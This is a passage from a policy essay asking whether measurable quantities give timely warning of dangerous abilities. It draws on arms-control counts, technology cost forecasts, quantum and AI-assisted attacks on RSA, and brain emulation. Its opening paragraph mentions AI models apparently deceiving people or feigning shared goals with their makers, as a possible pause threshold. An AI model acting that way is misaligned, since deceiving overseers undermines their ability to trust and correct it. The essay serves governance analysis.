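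*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as though they had made promises years ago. Someone in 2020 might well have wanted a pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretend to share its makers' aims, and the post argues that models have now done this or come close. The example suggests that a threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing if nobody has written it down. It is weaker as a reason to pause today, because anyone choosing a threshold in hindsight can pick one that has already been crossed.

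### When does measurability change the outcome?

A measure is worth having for safety if it leads someone to act differently early enough to matter. This requires the warning time, minus any delay in taking and interpreting the reading, to be longer than the response time. The plausible range for *M* also has to be narrow enough that an alarm can come in time to be useful without coming so early that people dismiss it.

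Under those conditions, a measure helps some actors more than others. A regulator who needs eight months to bring an existing law into effect might learn of a dangerous ability three months before it arrives without a measure, and ten months before with one, so the measure would give her enough time to act. It would not help a parliament that needs five years to write a law from scratch. It would add little for a company that can withdraw a model within a day, provided the company can detect the ability before it does serious harm.

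The regulator must also have decided what she will do, have the power to do it when a company objects, and be able to reach enough of the developers who are close to the same ability. If she can stop only one of five, the other four may still develop it by nearly the original date.

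## Did counting weapons and materials give warning in arms control?

Arms control is the longest record of governments using numbers to judge a danger. Since 1922 they have counted or measured warship tonnage, missile launchers, the force of underground explosions and kilograms of uranium, often while the other side had reasons to mislead them. Much of this work was accurate. Governments more often misjudged what a number implied or what was happening in places they weren't monitoring.

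### Warship tonnage

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent an arms race. It limited the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, each country could still build any number of smaller warships displacing up to 10,000 tons.

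Tonnage was a reasonable thing to count because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, and its weight limited the guns and armour it could carry. But a ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the negotiators had to define a "standard displacement". The definition, which the history blog Naval Gazing (2018) quotes, covered a fully manned and armed ship with its provisions but without fuel or reserve boiler water, a condition in which no ship ever sailed. Governments declared their ships' displacement to one another, and no inspectors checked the figures.

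Navies responded by competing in cruisers, and built many of them up to the 10,000-ton limit. Britain, the United States and Japan did not cap their total cruiser tonnage as well until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives Japan's allowance for light cruisers as 100,450 tons. Japan then built the four ships of the Mogami class, which it reported at 8,500 tons each. Their real displacement was about 11,000 tons each, according to Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*. Japan therefore underreported the four ships by a total of about 10,000 tons, a tenth of its light cruiser allowance.

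That was a serious false declaration, but Japan could lie about a cruiser's weight far more easily than about its existence. A later post, Naval Gazing (2019), calls it unfair to dismiss the interwar treaties as ineffective, despite extensive cheating. This seems right as far as warning goes, because a rival navy that underestimates a ship's weight by a quarter is still much better off than one that doesn't know about the ship.

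### Launchers and warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in an interim agreement known as SALT I. They froze land-based silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement left out bombers and set no limit on warheads.

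Launchers could be counted from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the Soviets rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Each side therefore had to rely on its own satellites and other remote methods. A satellite can photograph a silo, but the photograph doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

Both countries later fitted their missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris and Cochran (1997) count 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in July 1975, the same number as in 1967. But 550 of them could now carry three warheads each, so the force could carry 2,100 warheads instead of 1,000. The Soviet increase was larger. Norris and Cochran put Soviet strategic warheads, including those on submarines and bombers, at 2,550 in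 1972, 4,518 in 1977 and 9,997 in 1985. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the Soviet build-up on land-based missiles to multiple warheads, which SALT I did not constrain.

This is an example of *substitution*, in which people shift their effort from what a rule measures to something it does not. It required no cheating and surprised nobody. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States had successfully tested multiple warheads in the year before the talks opened, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the negotiators placed no restrictions on them.

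The number of launchers almost stopped growing in 1972, but the danger continued to grow. Governments knew this because they also watched missile tests, but warheads remained hard to count. Even in 1997, Norris and Cochran had to assume that each Soviet missile carried either its maximum load or the number in a treaty's counting rules, though they doubted that every missile did. Inspectors later counted the warheads on missiles directly under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010.

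### The force of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists could not directly measure the yield (the energy released) of a Soviet test. They recorded its seismic waves at stations around the world, calculated a magnitude, and converted this into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a history of the treaty, shows how the conversion went wrong.

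The formula came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries the waves better, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal. Later measurements make it possible to estimate the size of the error. For a yield of *W* kilotons, a report from the National Academies gives these formulas:

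- Nevada: magnitude = 0.86 log₁₀ *W* + 3.87
- East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 0.77 log₁₀ *W* + 4.45

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.13, which the Nevada formula converts to roughly 420 kilotons. By the same arithmetic, any Soviet test above about 48 kilotons would have looked like a violation.

American scientists had good reason to expect the Nevada formula to overestimate Soviet tests. In 1965 an 80-kiloton test in Alaska had come out as 300 kilotons on that formula. In 1977, after the United States had privately accused the Soviets of violations, a scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction for Kazakhstan. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction applied to the later formulas, a legal 150-kiloton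 test still looks like about 250 kilotons.

The panel had accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would produce.

More measurements of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the error from geology pushed every reading in the same direction. At the time, scientists could estimate a yield to within a factor of two in 95 per cent of cases. Combining two independent methods reduces only the random part of that uncertainty, to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Correcting the geological error required recording explosions of known size at the Soviet site.

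The treaty provided for an exchange of this kind of data once both countries had ratified it. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Their doubts helped delay an exchange of data that could have settled the question. The two governments exchanged data in June 1988, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990.

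In one of those experiments, in Nevada in 1988, Soviet scientists watched the Americans demonstrate an on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. The method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments had measured the same test at 140 kilotons, as planned.

Van der Vink and Paine believe American officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they opposed further limits on testing. Paine worked for an advocacy group, and motives are hard to prove, but the seismology doesn't depend on the officials' motives. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the incorrect accusations on a failure to account for differences between the test sites.

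Even an accurate estimate of yield would have become less useful over time. The 150-kiloton limit did not take effect until April 1976, and before then the United States tested warheads at two to seven times that yield. Weapons designers also became better at using smaller tests to predict how a large warhead would perform. By 1990 the limit constrained them less than it would have in 1974.

### Kilograms of uranium

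The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both elements are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. The agency measures material in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is its estimate of the material needed for one weapon, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a state could build a weapon with an eighth to a half of these amounts.

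States declare their material, and inspectors check the declarations by counting and weighing containers, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The agency chose these intervals so that it would detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon.

The original inspection system focused on declared sites, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at secret ones. Governments responded by negotiating Additional Protocols, under which inspectors can visit almost any location in a participating state. Baker knows of no major failure of the strengthened system, though inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

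For Iran, governments converted quantities of material into a *breakout time*, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the work of building the bomb. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that Iran's breakout time had fallen from at least a year to probably one or two weeks. At that speed, a state could complete a breakout between two monthly inspections. Baker cites critics who argue that the agency's inspection intervals are out of date because enrichment has become much faster.

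The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stockpile was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but a bombing campaign by Israel and the United States began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

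Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran cites security concerns, and a new war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, inspectors worked only at the undamaged Bushehr plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

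To estimate breakout time, analysts need to know the size and enrichment of the stockpile and how many centrifuges still work. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, so any estimate for late 2026 depends on assumptions about what survived. The count had given plenty of warning that Iran was getting closer to a weapon. Two governments then used force and Iran kept the inspectors out, which left other countries without a reliable count.

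### A programme with little to count

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, just as it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The convention had no inspections, and there was no obvious quantity to count.

The programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). One building at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, contained ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. But very little was visible from outside, and even fermenters that large were of limited help to an observer, because manufacturers also use fermenters to make medicines, dairy products and alcoholic drinks.

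Western agencies had clues. They had photographs from 1957 of a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, but in a 1965 report the US declined to classify the island as a test site, partly because it had no sophisticated airstrip and did not resemble American proving grounds. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the 1980s American analysts had linked at least seven military facilities to the programme and believed the Soviets were trying to engineer pathogens. They were right, but Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, recalled that such estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had gone beyond the evidence too often.

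The defector Vladimir Pasechnik changed officials' minds. He had directed one of the programme's institutes and fled to Britain in October 1989, though according to Zilinskas the public did not learn his story until 1994. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the programme's civilian arm, defected in 1992 and gave far more detail, but an American scientist still dismissed his description of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy".

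Defectors can also mislead. In 2002, when UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years, US intelligence stated with "high confidence" that the country had an active biological weapons programme. It did not, and the claim that it had mobile weapons laboratories relied on one defector. Inspectors had done much better. During the 1991 war, coalition aircraft destroyed a baby-milk factory and missed Al Hakam, a dedicated biological weapons plant, but by 1995 persistent UN inspectors had forced Iraq to admit making biological agents.

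### Which counts worked?

| Quantity | Hard to hide? | Stable link to the threat? | Access for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship tonnage | Ships yes, their exact weight no | Fairly stable for large ships, but navies shifted to cruisers | No inspections |
| Missile launchers | Yes | No, warheads per missile rose | Only under later treaties |
| Seismic magnitude | Yes | Yes at any one site, once calibrated | From 1988 |
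| Nuclear material | Yes at declared sites, less so elsewhere | Yes | Yes, while the state allows it |
| Biological weapons | No | No agreed quantity | None until 1991 |

Nuclear material ranks best of the five and is the only one with all three advantages, at least while access lasts. Something large and distinctive helps most at first, when outsiders are trying to find out whether a project exists. Access then lets them check declarations and correct their own mistakes, as the United States could have done much earlier with data from Kazakhstan.

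It is harder to notice that a count has stopped tracking the danger than that inspectors have been shut out. Launcher counts stayed accurate and reassuring while the number of warheads multiplied.

Five selected cases cannot prove a general rule. The record may also look better than it was, because undiscovered violations aren't counted as failures. Most of these counts measured how many weapons of an existing kind a state had. Only the tracking of nuclear material measured how close a state was to an ability it lacked, which is the kind of measurement people want for AI.

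### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Baker compares nuclear verification with verifying one kind of AI rule, which covers training models on thousands of specialised chips. He treats the chips as roughly equivalent to uranium. He concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than ones that states have already managed.

A government might not want to disclose where its data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

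The preparation he proposes includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly if they later want to. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected every nuclear facility in a country.

Baker argues persuasively that inspectors could check a rule about chips. His argument gives weaker support to the idea that counting chips would give warning, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Critics of the significant quantity of nuclear material think it may be up to eight times too high, but physics prevents the true figure from falling very far. If AI methods improved threefold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, the computing needed for a given ability would fall eightfold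 in less than two years. Baker accepts that governments would have to keep updating any threshold.

Finished models are also much easier to move than uranium. An inspector can discover that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing from a store, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original and every chip in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Baker thinks governments are less willing to accept costly inspections for AI, at least until the risks seem more pressing. Serious nuclear arms control began after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and inspectors gained their strongest powers after Iraq nearly built a bomb. Waiting for a similar scare with AI would be reasonable only if the first one left enough time to build the inspection system.

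## Did civilian technologies with clear measures arrive when the measures said they would?

Governments that counted weapons had to allow for deception by their rivals. Makers of plastics or memory chips have less to hide, and records of their costs go back decades. Those records show how well people could have predicted progress when hardly anyone was trying to conceal it.

### Forecasting a cost from its past

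For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost data on each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They tested six formulas for how costs fall by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

Two formulas performed well. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles, as with solar modules. Wright's law performed slightly better, but the two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−*mt*) and total production grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to total production raised to the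 power −*m*/*g*, which is Wright's law.

Which law is right matters to anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive. Buying more units speeds up progress if Wright's law is right, but doesn't change how fast costs fall if Moore's is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster can't use one law to check the other.

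Forecast errors grow with time. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about twofold either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of about fivefold.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated progress as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Later years do not make up for a shock, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent dearer than expected, the forecast for every later year goes up by 20 per cent as well. The expected squared error of a forecast is then roughly:

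**K²(τ + τ²/m)**

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead being forecast, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks accumulating, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data.

Farmer and Lafond compared this with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, and the errors grew with the horizon in about this way. Their estimates of drift and shock size imply the following typical errors (one standard deviation) for a forecast ten years ahead. Dividing the error by the drift converts it into time.

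| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 2.4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 3.9-fold | 3.0 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.7-fold | 5.4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 35-fold | 4.2 years |

The real errors were about 1.4 times as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones.

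When a forecast is used for warning, its error in time matters more than its error in cost. Sequencing costs fall so fast that a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 35 and still be off by only about four years. Forecasts one year ahead are better, but the same formula gives a typical error of about six months for transistors and a year for sequencing. Those errors are large when the whole warning may last ten and a half months, as in the earlier example.

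This record probably makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs did not fall significantly. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and experts had underestimated its cost for decades by a factor of about three. Someone making a forecast in 1960 could not have known which technologies to drop. All the technologies in the data also worked already and had been on sale for years, and it is easier to predict the price of a working product than to predict when a product will first work.

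### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a figure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation counts jumps of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

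AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, and 39 of the jumps were large. But many of the trends were too irregular to predict reliably, and the paper treats 48 of the 63 events behind the jumps as doubtful for this reason. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and clear, and these affected 12 of the trends.

Even 12 in 38 is closer to an upper bound than an average, because the cases came from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, of which perhaps four would pass the stricter test.

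Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what people measure and how they extend the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none if one fits a curve that steepens faster than either. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. Energy released per dollar showed no clear jump, so someone who tracked only cost in 1945 might have noticed nothing unusual, though the cost data are weak.

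Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. They occurred in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Perhaps a rich client can push one feature far beyond the rest, while improving the whole product takes longer. A broad measure may therefore be easier to forecast, but it could also hide a leap in one dangerous ability.

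Some jumps were easy to predict from information other than the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, raised the speed of messages to a level that the trend would have reached about 2,000 years later. Past speeds did not indicate that this would happen, but the public knew that ships had tried to lay a cable the year before.

### Chips, where the forecast became a plan

In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives about 109 billion in 2022. Nvidia's H100, released that year, has 80 billion, which puts it less than a year behind the predicted pace.

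One reason for this accuracy is that the industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development, as *The real cost of sequencing* points out. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers also published shared roadmaps with targets for each generation of chips. Each generation needed lenses, chemicals and design software to be ready at the same time, so a supplier gained little by being years early and risked losing customers by being late.

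The forecast held partly because thousands of people worked to meet it. A field may be less predictable if its developers have no common timetable or are trying to surprise one another.

The forecast also looks better for transistors per chip than for density. The 4004 had an area of 12 square millimetres and the H100 has 814. Density doubled about every 2.7 years between the two, and larger chips accounted for the rest of the growth in transistors per chip. This compares a small chip with one of the largest on the market, but it shows how an industry can keep a widely quoted measure on forecast by changing something else, in this case chip size.

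Transistor counts also became a poor predictor of how fast an ordinary program would run, after predicting it well for thirty years. During those years, chips with more transistors ran at higher clock speeds. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds levelled off at around 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster chips got too hot, while transistor counts kept rising.

### Sequencing, where a new method broke the trend

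A long, smooth trend often combines several technologies. As *The real cost of sequencing* describes, each one improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off while the next takes over. The overall trend stays smooth if the successor arrives on time and is only somewhat better, but in genome sequencing the successor was far better.

According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a fall of about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have cost $4.7 million in October 2008, but it cost about $340,000, a price the old trend would not have reached until late 2014. By October 2011 the cost was below $8,000, about twelve years ahead of the old trend.

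The cause was a new kind of machine that reads many DNA fragments at once. Manufacturers had been selling these machines since 2005, and the large sequencing centres switched to them around the start of 2008. Someone following the equipment could have seen the change coming two years ahead, when it was still invisible in the cost curve.

In twelve months, sequencing costs fell about six years ahead of the trend. That jump would be too small for AI Impacts to count, but it would still be a serious problem for a government that needs five years to pass and enforce a law.

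### Codes, where people watched the wrong number

Public-key cryptography lets two computers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can read the messages. In RSA-2048, that product is 2,048 bits long.

A large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly, so the number of qubits, the basic units of such a machine, became a widely followed measure. But the estimated number needed was falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million error-prone qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, the figure now given on *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors attacks on RSA. He assumed the same hardware quality but found more efficient ways to run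 the calculation and allowed it several days instead of eight hours.

The requirement therefore fell about twentyfold in six years. If the best machines doubled their qubits every year, that fall alone would bring the danger forward by more than four years without showing up in any qubit count. The largest number factored on a quantum computer is a more direct measure, but it would have been even less informative. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the record with the relevant method is 21.

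The usual measure of progress in factoring on ordinary computers is the largest challenge number anyone has factored. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, dates one record to February 2020, when a team factored the 829-bit RSA-250. The next came on 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Reports differ on whether AI helped. According to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, it seemingly did not, but a later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents.

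AI certainly helped with the next one. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* factoring an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running throughout.

The 2026 records came after six years without a new one, later than the earlier trend implied. A straight line through the 512-bit record of August 1999 and the 829-bit record of 2020 reaches 896 bits in mid-2024. The long pause was probably due to how few people were trying, since a member of the team behind the 2020 record told Hall that RSA-260 should be only about three times as hard to factor as RSA-250. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering, not new mathematics, and listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December.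 It estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same method, a gap of about 35 doublings of computing power.

This estimate is reassuring about only one kind of attack. In September 2026, researchers forged RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reports that the technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete, and lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures and factor keys at 1,024 bits. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

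New mathematics is even harder to track. Cryptographers come to trust a system when it survives repeated attempts to break it, so one of the few public signs of its strength is how long it has lasted, which increases steadily until someone breaks it. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when, in July 2026, researchers using one of Anthropic's models found an attack that significantly weakens it (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack affected no system in use.

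The next discovery did concern cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

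The first official public notice had come three days earlier and was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Outsiders had no number to help them decide how worried to be. The companies knew earlier because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

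### Growth rates and finishing lines

The civilian record supports moderate confidence in estimates of how fast a measure will grow over the next few years (*g* in the warning-time model), especially when an industry is improving one method step by step. It gives much less support to estimates of *M*, the level at which a dangerous ability arrives. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond forecast costs, which did not require them to estimate a threshold. Cryptography did have a threshold, but the estimate of it for quantum computers changed twentyfold in six years, and AI-assisted mathematics opened another route that qubit counts could not measure.

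Observers should therefore revise their estimate of what an ability requires as often as they revise their forecast of what developers will have. It also helps to follow tools that could start a new trend, such as the sequencing machines of 2005.

Tracking the wrong measure can still do some good if it leads people to prepare. Fear of quantum computers prompted the US standards body NIST to adopt new cryptographic standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect these standards because they rest on different mathematics. A defence against quantum computers therefore also worked against a danger that people were not tracking. This was partly luck, since HAWK was also designed to resist quantum computers.

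The timetable for retiring RSA worked out less well. *Is RSA broken?* lists 2030 as NIST's date for deprecating RSA and 2035 for disallowing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

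## Would brain emulation be easier to see coming than AI, and safer?

Brain emulation only partly suits a strategy that favours measurable routes. In a talk on the subject, the economist Robin Hanson lists three requirements: a lot of fast computers, detailed brain scans, and models of each type of brain cell. A brain has a fixed number of neurons, so a project can count how many it has mapped. Outsiders can follow the scanning and the computers fairly well, but the cell models are much harder to follow.

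### Scanning

A useful scan has to show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Technicians usually get this detail by imaging slices tens of nanometres thick with electron microscopes. Software then traces the neurons, and people proofread the result for places where it has split one neuron into several or merged several into one. Researchers call the finished wiring map a connectome.

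Zanichelli and colleagues report complete connectomes only for small animals, including about ten *C. elegans* roundworms and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped block of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The largest mapped block of human brain is about the same size, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The mapped volume would have to double about twenty times to cover a whole human brain.

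Cost per neuron is probably a better guide than volume, since cost is a large part of what limits mapping. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100. Mouse neurons are bigger and branch more, and Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, calculates that a billion-dollar project could map a mouse brain if the cost per neuron were $10, or a human brain if it were one cent. Starting from $1,000, costs would have to fall a hundredfold for the mouse and a hundred-thousandfold for the human.

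The cost of mapping a brain may fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks a project could do it in about five years, for between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. The estimate has dropped at least twentyfold in about three years, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain to confirm it. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can detect synapses. They can also give each neuron its own combination of coloured protein tags.

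Someone extending the old cost curve in 2023 would probably have failed to predict this, much as people failed to predict the sudden fall in sequencing costs. Scanning would still be hard to overlook. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and outsiders will be able to see whether it succeeds.

### Turning a scan into a working model

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one fires or how the connections change as an animal learns. Researchers can find out some of this by recording living brains. One measure of their progress is the number of neurons they record multiplied by the readings they take from each one per second. According to Schons, researchers in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now sample about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings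 a second. Taking 200 readings a second from every neuron would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human brain. If recording kept improving at its average rate over the past forty years, it would reach the rate needed for a mouse brain in about 26 years and for a human brain in about 55.

That trend may well stop short of comprehensive recordings of mammalian brains, because microscopes cannot image deep into a living brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely challenging. They propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. Nobody has worked out those rules, and no measure shows how close anyone is. Researchers also don't know which biological details an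 emulation needs. It might have to include hormones, individual proteins or the brain's many cells that are not neurons.

The worm *C. elegans* shows how badly the scanning measure can mislead. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The scanning and hardware have therefore been ready for about four decades, at least for a simple model, but no one has fully emulated the worm. Current models reproduce only some of its behaviours. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still and less than a third when it moves freely, partly because its head swings too fast for software to track.

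A better measure of the neuroscience would test the models themselves. In 2025, a team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google published the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, which tests how well a model predicts the future activity of about 70,000 neurons in one young fish. It gives the field a score that outsiders can follow. But a model could predict activity well without reproducing its causes, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of behaviour and of how a model responds when someone switches particular neurons on or off. When they rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten features, none scored highly on all ten.

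### Computing power

Hardware is the furthest along of the three. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. Schons lists the shortcuts they took. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, when a real neuron has five to ten times as many. The team also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells.

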